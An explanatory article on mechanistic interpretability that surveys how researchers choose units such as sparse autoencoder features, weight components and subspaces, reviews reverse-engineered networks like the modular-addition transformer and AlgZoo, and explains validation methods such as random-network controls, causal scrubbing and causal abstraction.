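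The original lamp network shows why the random amounts matter. When both switches are up, the lamp should be off. The network depends on the "add the switches" instruction for this input, but a plain ablation doesn't reveal this, because the lamp stays off when the instruction is deleted completely. If a partial ablation halves the instruction instead, neuron A gets the value 1, neuron B gets the value 0, and the lamp turns on.

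Researchers first tried the 2025 method on toy models, and later on a single layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used a successor method on a full language model, though a tiny one by current standards, with four layers and 67 million weights. The new method uses both random ablations and ablations that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. Bushnaq's team divided the model's 24 main weight tables into about 10,000 components that were in use. Processing a token required 205 of them on average. Many of the components had recognisable roles. For example, one pair in an attention layer detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". Components often spanned several attention heads, which SAEs and transcoders have struggled to handle.

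The result is promising but not close to exact. When the supposedly unimportant components were randomly ablated, the model predicted text as well as it had after 27% of its training. Under the strictest version of the test, that fell to 8%. When the optimiser searched for damaging ablations for 20 steps, the model's outputs were still partly sensible, but after 160 steps they had almost nothing in common with the original outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the method defines a component as unimportant if every permitted ablation of it is harmless.

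The researchers also found that their weight components preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, but the two methods had been trained for different goals. When the goals matched, this advantage disappeared, although the weight components held up better when scored on a goal they had not been trained for.

### Shapes and subspaces

SAEs, transcoders and rank-one components all work with single directions, but some concepts seem to need more than one. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that a group of SAE features in GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. The circle places Sunday next to Monday, which a list of seven separate features would leave out, and "three days later" is three-sevenths of a turn from any starting day.

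Such cases led some researchers to propose that the unit is a geometric shape or a subspace (a flat region, such as a line or a plane, through the larger space). Sharkey and colleagues think the SAE approach fails to account for the geometry of features. If a network treats two concepts alike because their vectors lie close together, a list that treats features as unrelated will not explain why. They add that this gap is much more serious if an explanation has to cover how every feature relates to every other than if it only has to cover how each feature relates to its close neighbours.

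Olah's essay describes something similar one level up. Features in image models often come in families, such as curve detectors that differ only in orientation, and the weights between them follow the same pattern. He hoped such families would make millions of features manageable, as a clear structure does for a large database. But he had seen them mostly in image models, and suspected that superposition hides them in language models.

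### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, proposed a different kind of unit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the procedure as measuring an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The lens picks out internal patterns that each correspond to a word the model is poised to use, whether or not it then uses it. Together, these patterns make up what the researchers call the J-space.

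According to Anthropic, these patterns are weaker than other activations but can serve many purposes. When the pattern for "France" is active, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describes the J-space as a part of the activations that lies in a band of intermediate layers and that the model can report on.

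An SAE selects directions that help to reconstruct an activation. The Jacobian lens selects them by their effect on the model's later output, so each comes with a label and some evidence that it matters. But the lens covers only part of what the model does. Anthropic reports that most of a language model's work, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The lens would presumably also miss concepts that have no word of their own, so it seems better suited to studying a model's deliberate reasoning than to dividing up the whole network.

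### Are the units in the model or in the method?

Every method described so far builds in a preference. SAEs favour descriptions with few active features, parameter decomposition favours simple components, and the Jacobian lens favours words. A sceptic can therefore object that the units come from the method, not the model. The objection matters because Olah hoped that a complete set of features might one day let researchers check claims about everything a model could do, such as "this model will never lie". If the units merely suit the method, there might be no complete set to check.

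Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs fulfil this hope. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features that only divided the same information more finely would be redundant there, and many were. But 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Inserting features of this kind tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstructions.

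Researchers tested whether the 49,152 features of a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) were atomic by training another SAE on the features' directions. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the features are not simply the sums of their parts.

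The sparsity penalty helps to explain these compound features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the simple penalty is 2λ for the pair but 1.41λ for a single "blue square" feature. The larger dictionary therefore scores better, even though the network itself may represent colour and shape separately.

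The dictionary an SAE learns may also not be unique, because training starts from random weights and a different start can produce a different dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

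In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features vary between training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the model was smaller and the dictionary much smaller. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. With longer training, the share of unstable features fell but levelled off at around 8%.

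The unstable features mattered less. Removing them did little damage to the SAE's reconstructions or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Labels mentioned fragments of words for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. The choice of method also affects how reproducible the units are. Using the simple penalty instead of TopK made 81% of the features stable and almost none unstable, but the reconstructions captured 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%.

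Individual unstable features differed between runs, but the subspaces they spanned largely recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often find the same subspace but with different axes, much as two people could draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. They built an artificial example in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The example shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. The recurring subspaces also have an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance.

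One control experiment is evidence against the most sceptical reading. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling could still produce high-scoring descriptions of the resulting features, so a plausible label is weak evidence of a real unit. But the share of stable features was far smaller than in the trained model, so the stability found there must come partly from what that model had learned.

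Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept that SAE features are not a unique decomposition, but argue that the choice of unit is a hypothesis to test, not just a matter of convenience. They say a researcher should first state exactly which behaviour needs explaining, then check the levels above and below the proposed unit. If a single neuron seems responsible, for example, the researcher should check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it. In one part of the brain, experimenters could still read off the details of a task after excluding the neurons that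 seemed to specialise in it.

The next step is to look for what stays the same across training runs and models, and to change the unit if something else proves more stable. Hu and colleagues mention the recurring subspaces as one example. Another is that models of different sizes may carry out the same algorithm with different attention heads, which suggests the algorithm is a better unit than the heads.

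This reply means giving up on finding one correct dictionary in advance, and it works only if a test can show that a proposed unit is wrong. The circle of weekdays can be tested this way. If it is the right unit for questions about dates, a researcher should be able to remove everything from a weekday's vector except its position on the circle, and the model should still correctly name the day three days after Friday. If it doesn't, the model was using something that the circle leaves out.

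## How completely has any network been reverse-engineered?

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with very small networks that perform a single task. In language models, they have explained particular behaviours, usually leaving out large parts of the computation.

### A transformer that adds on a clock

The best-known success is the small transformer that Sharkey and colleagues cite for its wave-based method of clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and about 227,000 weights. It receives each number as a separate token, with no indication that 5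 comes after 4, and scores each of the 113 possible answers.

There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to solve nearly all the unseen sums as well. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

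They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. To add two numbers on a clock, you turn the hand by the first amount and then by the second. If the total goes past the top, the hand keeps going round and stops at the remainder. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates.

The network uses several such circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, going from one number to the next takes k/113 of a full turn. If w stands for that angle, 2πk/113, the calculation for the sum of a and b has three steps:

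- The first table of weights turns the two tokens into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
- The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these numbers together and combine the products. By two standard identities, cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) equals cos(w(a+b)), and sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) equals sin(w(a+b)). The network now has the position of the sum, although it never computed a + b as an ordinary number.
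- For each possible answer c, the output weights hold fixed values of cos(wc) and sin(wc). The network computes cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

The score for c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over the frequencies in use. When c is the right answer, a+b−c is 0 or 113, so every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1.

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand with 7 in place of 113. Let a be 5 and b be 4. Their sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and the number 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. Combining them gives:

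- cosine of the sum: 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
- sine of the sum: 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are also the cosine and sine of 2, so the score for c = 2 is 0.050 + 0.950 = 1. The number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, so the score for c = 3 is 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623. The right answer wins, but not by much. Adding the scores for k = 2 and k = 3 widens the gap:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
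|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 times 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every wrong answer scores fairly high at one of these frequencies and very low at another.

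### The evidence for the clock method

Some of the evidence comes directly from the weights. Nanda and colleagues broke the network's first table of weights into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduced the table of weights leading from the MLP neurons to the scores with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

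The researchers then checked whether the MLP layer supplies the cosine and sine of the sum. They projected the neuron activations onto the ten directions that the output weights use, and compared the results with the values that the identities predict. The predictions accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency also accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

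The last tests changed the network as it ran. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss (a measure of error in the scores) rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. When they deleted everything from the scores except the waves at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts of the scores not covered by the account were doing slight harm. Blocking the ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from blind guessing.

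The account also helped to explain grokking. The researchers measured the waves throughout training and found that the clock method started to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network could solve unseen sums. The sudden improvement came only after about 9,400 passes, as training removed the memorised answers. Accuracy tests alone would have shown no progress in between.

Nanda and colleagues say they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which is fair if the claim covers only the algorithm and not every detail of the network. Their formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons do not fit the simple pattern well. They also found that two of the four attention heads mostly make the waves larger, but could only speculate about why the network uses half its heads for this.

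### The same task, solved differently

Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. All four used the clock method, but with three or four frequencies instead of five, and mostly different ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. One finding was that networks with an MLP layer and no attention used every available frequency, whereas transformers used far fewer. The paper argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers these cases.

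Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, gives a general reason for the variety. Training rewards a network for its outputs, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so a detailed study of one network may describe accidents of one training run. Schiffman therefore looks for "algorithmic cores", small subspaces of the activations that are both necessary and sufficient for a task and that recur in independently trained models. In transformers that learned modular addition, a compact core formed at the moment of grokking. As training continued, the same computation spread over many redundant copies. Someone who reverse-engineered the network soon after grokking would therefore find the same method as someone who did so much later, but implemented quite differently.

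*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a strong candidate for the most complete explanation of that year, uses experiments and mathematical analysis to study two-layer networks without attention. It sets out to explain how the trained features produce the right answer and why training arrives at those features from random weights, which the 2023 account left largely open. It attributes the training result to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network succeed because their random starting weights happened to suit the task. The paper then uses both results to explain grokking, the shift from memorisation to generalisation. This account is fuller than the one from 2023, but it covers a simpler network doing the same task.

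Modular addition may also be an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians already knew an elegant solution, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise its trigonometric identities in the network. Nobody has a comparable solution for continuing an English sentence.

### Two names in GPT-2

In 2022, Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text. They chose a narrow behaviour called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once.

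Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, describes the result in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a very complex circuit for a simple behaviour. The account identifies over two dozen attention heads that matter for one kind of sentence, and roughly what each contributes. It treats each head as a whole unit, although each has 64 channels, the separate numbers that it reads and passes on, which makes more than 1,500 channels in total. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which contain about twice as many weights as the attention heads in a model of this design.

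Dividing the model into smaller units makes a circuit more detailed, but also much larger. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in ordinary language models contained thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Nobody could read such a circuit the way one can read the three steps of the clock method.

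### Training a model to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training new models that would be easier to take apart. During training, they forced more and more of the weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations.

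An automatic procedure found the circuit for a task by removing as many parts of the model as possible while the rest still gave the correct continuation a probability of about 86% on average. It fixed each removed part at its average activation over the training data. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

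The simplest circuit closes a string of text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the output. The complete circuit has nine connections and 12 parts, including the places where neurons read and write.

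A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another head uses a high average to detect that one list lies inside another. If this account is right, the model should fail to detect nesting in a very long list, because the few open brackets count for less in the average. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar capability failed in the same way. The researchers had used a mechanism to predict behavior on untested inputs, which is what Sharkey and colleagues require of understanding.

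Even these circuits are less complete than they look. The string-closing circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The others presumably serve different tasks. Only some of the components had the same clear meaning across all the training data. The bracket circuit leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit for a third task, tracking whether a variable holds text or a set, as only partially interpretable. They chose these three tasks for close study because the circuits appeared simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

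Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models with the same ability. Making a model's weights sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model can offset some of the loss, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect models of this kind ever to match the leading systems.

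Gao and colleagues also tested whether a sparse model could help explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model to match an already trained ordinary model, along with layers called bridges that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the "double or single" signal in the sparse model and carried the change across to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

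A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It defines two checks that an explanation of a weight must pass, and applies them to OpenAI's sparse model, to a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and to an ordinary language model with 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the ordinary ones. This is a step towards explaining a whole model instead of 20 chosen tasks. But explaining individual weights does not yet reveal the algorithm they implement together, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

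### Attribution graphs in production models

Anthropic's researchers took the opposite approach in 2025 and accepted a rougher explanation to study the models the company offers to customers. They replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers. For one prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and the output, and drew the result as a network of arrows called an attribution graph.

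Gao and colleagues credit this method with producing circuits for various behaviours in production models, which their own method can't do. They also list what it omits. In the "Nobel Peace" example, a graph could show that an attention head carried information from the first word to the second, but it wouldn't fully explain why the head attended to "Nobel". Later work at Anthropic made progress on this, though the explanation usually involves many heads because of superposition.

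A second limitation is that a graph of one prompt explains only one output, so a general rule requires many graphs that agree. The connections between transcoder features should in principle hold for every text, but Gao and colleagues report that they are very noisy, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. Like any circuit built with a transcoder, the graph also partly describes the transcoder rather than the model. Gao's post describes the approach as giving up some rigour so that it can be used on the leading models.

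### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large ones completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 weights to the same degree, but failed.

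The smallest model the post analyses has 10 weights and handles sequences of two numbers, where the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two neurons and reads the numbers one at a time. ARC's analysis led to a cleaned-up version with weights of 1 and −1, which is easy to follow by hand. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the first number, the neurons hold 3 and 0. When the model reads the second, the first neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2, and the other computes 3 − 5, which becomes 0 because neurons can't go below zero. The scores for the two positions are then 2 and −2, so the model picks the first position, where the 3 is. If the order is reversed, the other neuron holds the 2 and the model picks the second position.

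The trained version does nearly the same, but two of the quantities that should cancel differ by about one part in 2,000. From that mismatch, ARC calculated that the model would be wrong about once in 13,000 attempts, which was very close to the error rate it measured.

That calculation illustrates ARC's unusually strict definition of an explanation. Explaining why a model performs well requires deducing its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC compares such an estimate with random sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting the errors. For the 10-weight model, a handful of operations gave an estimate as precise as one from tens of thousands of samples.

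ARC's test of "full understanding" goes further. It adds up the facts about the weights that researchers had to look up for the explanation, measured in bits (a yes-or-no fact is one bit), and any performance the explanation leaves unexplained. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The explanation of the 10-weight model came to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches that amount. The rule prevents researchers from passing the test by working through every case. That approach works for two neurons, but the number of cases grows exponentially as sequences get longer, and the list would soon contain more information than the model.

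For the 32-weight model, which handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC shortened the list by using approximate symmetries among the weights. Its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. The 432-weight model has 16 neurons, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understood five of its neurons. These include one that tracks the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another that records how far the latest number falls below the largest. Extending this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in their own design, and most of the other 11 have denser connections than the five they understood. They challenged others to estimate the trained model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

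Researchers can claim to have reverse-engineered a network with 227,000 weights but not one with 432, mostly because the two claims are held to different standards. Nanda and colleagues checked their formulas by running an edited network on the possible sums and seeing that it still worked. ARC wants a deduction that also accounts for the approximation errors, and it doubts that the field is close to this for most models in its collection.

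Readers have since explained more of the 432-weight model. One found a simple formula that closely fits four of the neurons, but had not examined most of the others. Martin Keane sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and noticed that if you know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is just multiplication and addition. He also wrote that this account was incomplete. To meet ARC's challenge, someone would still have to derive such patterns from the weights and use them to estimate the model's accuracy.

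ARC has reported progress of its own, but on untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of running the network on any particular input. On wide networks, its estimates were much better than those from sampling. ARC then launched a public contest to improve the method, also on random networks. The original challenge appears to still be open.

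### Could a person hold the explanation?

These difficulties might be temporary, or large networks might have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for the second possibility. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, more than a billion times the size of a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, the model could probably have been far smaller. They also cite neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

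Hendrycks and Hiscott think a summary that kept only a model's main patterns would leave out what matters most. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where accidents happen. They would rather study AI models as meteorologists study the weather, through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers took months to find the parts involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

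The clock network fits this argument quite well, even though half a page describes what its 227,000 weights do. Modular addition has a simple rule, and a programmer could replace the entire network with one line of code. Most of what a language model does has no such rule. Gao and colleagues themselves accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

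The comparison with a paragraph is less convincing. Programmers understand the Linux kernel well enough to find and correct its faults because they can study one part at a time, though nobody expects to fit the whole kernel into a paragraph. The bracket circuit also shows that a short explanation can account for unusual cases, since the explanation led Gao and colleagues to the failure on very long lists.

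Gao argues in his post that researchers can measure whether they are getting closer to full understanding, though he doesn't claim it is certain to be possible. They could, for example, replace a model's activations with the values that the explanations predict and see how much worse the model performs, or apply causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps activations which ought to be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Gao says every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest such measures, so he favours using weaker ones for now and moving to stronger ones as methods improve. His main example of progress is that half a dozen channels and neurons explain a behaviour in a sparse model, whereas the 2022 circuit involved two dozen heads for a behaviour of similar complexity. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained a new model to be simple whereas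 the earlier researchers studied one that already existed. Outside the chosen circuits, a randomly selected neuron in the sparse models is also much harder to interpret.

The first commenter under the post questions the goal itself. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about an AI system, the commenter considers it unattainable, because the system has absorbed more detail from the world than anyone can hold in mind. Gao might answer that the person only needs to look up the details relevant to each question. But to be certain of an answer, the person would have to rule out every hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could make it wrong, which again requires knowing all the detail. Even answers that are well supported but not certain are hard to get in practice, the commenter says, because some attention heads counteract the behaviour under study and others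 compensate when a researcher disables a part. The commenter also sees no reason to call the work ambitious if it settles for such answers.

This rejoinder refutes the idea that a person could understand everything, but it doesn't address Gao's claim that explanations are getting better. It also assumes that a person has to do the checking. ARC has dropped that assumption and wants an algorithm that deduces facts about a model directly from its weights, whether or not anyone can follow the deduction. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability.

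## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

An explanation can be simple enough for anyone to follow and still be false. Hu and colleagues separate several claims that researchers often run together. In order of strength, a researcher might show that:

1. a property can be read from the model's activations
2. the model uses that property
3. a certain part of the model affects the behaviour
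4. that part does a particular job
5. the jobs fit together into a mechanism

Evidence for one of these claims leaves the later ones open.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for similar false findings by applying interpretability methods to networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find.

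In one experiment, researchers trained probes on BERT, a language model from Google, to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing in every layer. The researchers then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes did well on those too, and the results for the trained model were not significantly better in any layer. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful".

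Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The vectors that a small model assigns to tokens before its first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. After random layers the figure fell to about 38%, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than the trained model's raw score suggests.

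The proposed remedy is to compare the trained model with random copies. A researcher counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained model, adds one, and divides by the total number of copies plus one to get a p-value. With 20 copies the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much compute. It can show whether training added the information, but not whether the model uses it.

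### From use to mechanism

To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change or remove that information and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where experimenters can read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will classify it.

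Ablation can show that a part affects the behaviour, but the size of the effect may be misleading. One reason is self-repair, in which later parts, such as backup heads, compensate for the ablated part. If a head adds 10 points to the score of the right answer and its backups restore 7, ablating it lowers the score by only 3. The amount of self-repair also varies between inputs.

Ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover if the region is permanently destroyed. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that receive the region's signals, so it exaggerates what the region itself contributes.

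Even an accurate measure of a part's importance doesn't show what the part computes. To learn that, a researcher needs to test an input for which rival descriptions predict different outputs. In the lamp network, neuron B might detect that both switches are up, or it might measure how far their total exceeds 1. The two descriptions agree whenever each switch is fully up or fully down. With both switches at 0.75, a detector should give either 0 or 1, but B gives 0.5, so the second description is better.

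Experiments on several parts at once can show how their functions are connected. When a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. Each half can apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown.

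### Causal scrubbing

Two stricter methods test a hypothesis about a whole computation at once. One, described in *Causal Scrubbing* by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the observation that any precise hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps as many of them as the hypothesis allows and measures how much worse the model performs.

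The following example is adapted from Redwood's. A network receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part F checks the first number, part S checks the second, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The third number and a leftover part, R, play no role. For the input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "yes", one round of scrubbing goes as follows:

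1. The hypothesis implies that D's activation on (5, 6, 7) is interchangeable with its activation on any other "yes" input. Pick one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
2. For (8, 0, 4), the first check succeeds and the second fails. Compute F on a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as 4, and S on one whose second number is not, such as 2. Fill in the other numbers that F and S receive at random.
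3. Compute R on any random input.
4. Run D on this mixture of activations, and compare the network's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The researcher repeats this for many inputs and compares the average error with that of the unmodified network. Suppose F really checks whether the first number is greater than 5. F then fails on the 4 in step 2, S fails on the 2, and the network wrongly answers "no". Ablating R would not have exposed this mistake.

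Redwood Research replaces R's activations with activations from other inputs to test the claim that R carries no relevant information. These replacements stay within the range of values the network normally produces but are unrelated to the current input. Setting R to zero would instead test whether the network can do without R altogether.

A vague hypothesis, such as "the network somehow computes the answer", passes easily because it rules out almost nothing. Redwood therefore suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score, but concedes that the method can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis.

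Few explanations of real models have been tested so strictly. Leo Gao admits that every current method, including his own team's weight-sparse circuits, scores zero on the strongest available measures. The circuits have passed only a weaker ablation test. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter measures because their results will look no better than earlier ones, so he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

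### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compares a network directly with an algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm is matched with its own set of neurons. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change to its neurons.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might first compute S = x + y and then add z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, and keeps S at some location L. To test it, the researcher runs both the algorithm and the network on one input and replaces S, or the activations at L, with the value from a second input (x′, y′, z′). Both should now output:

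x′ + y′ + z

With (1, 2, 3) as the first input and (4, 5, 6) as the second, the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12, the hypothesis has passed one test, but a single swap proves little, as a comparison with rival hypotheses shows.

| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
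| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

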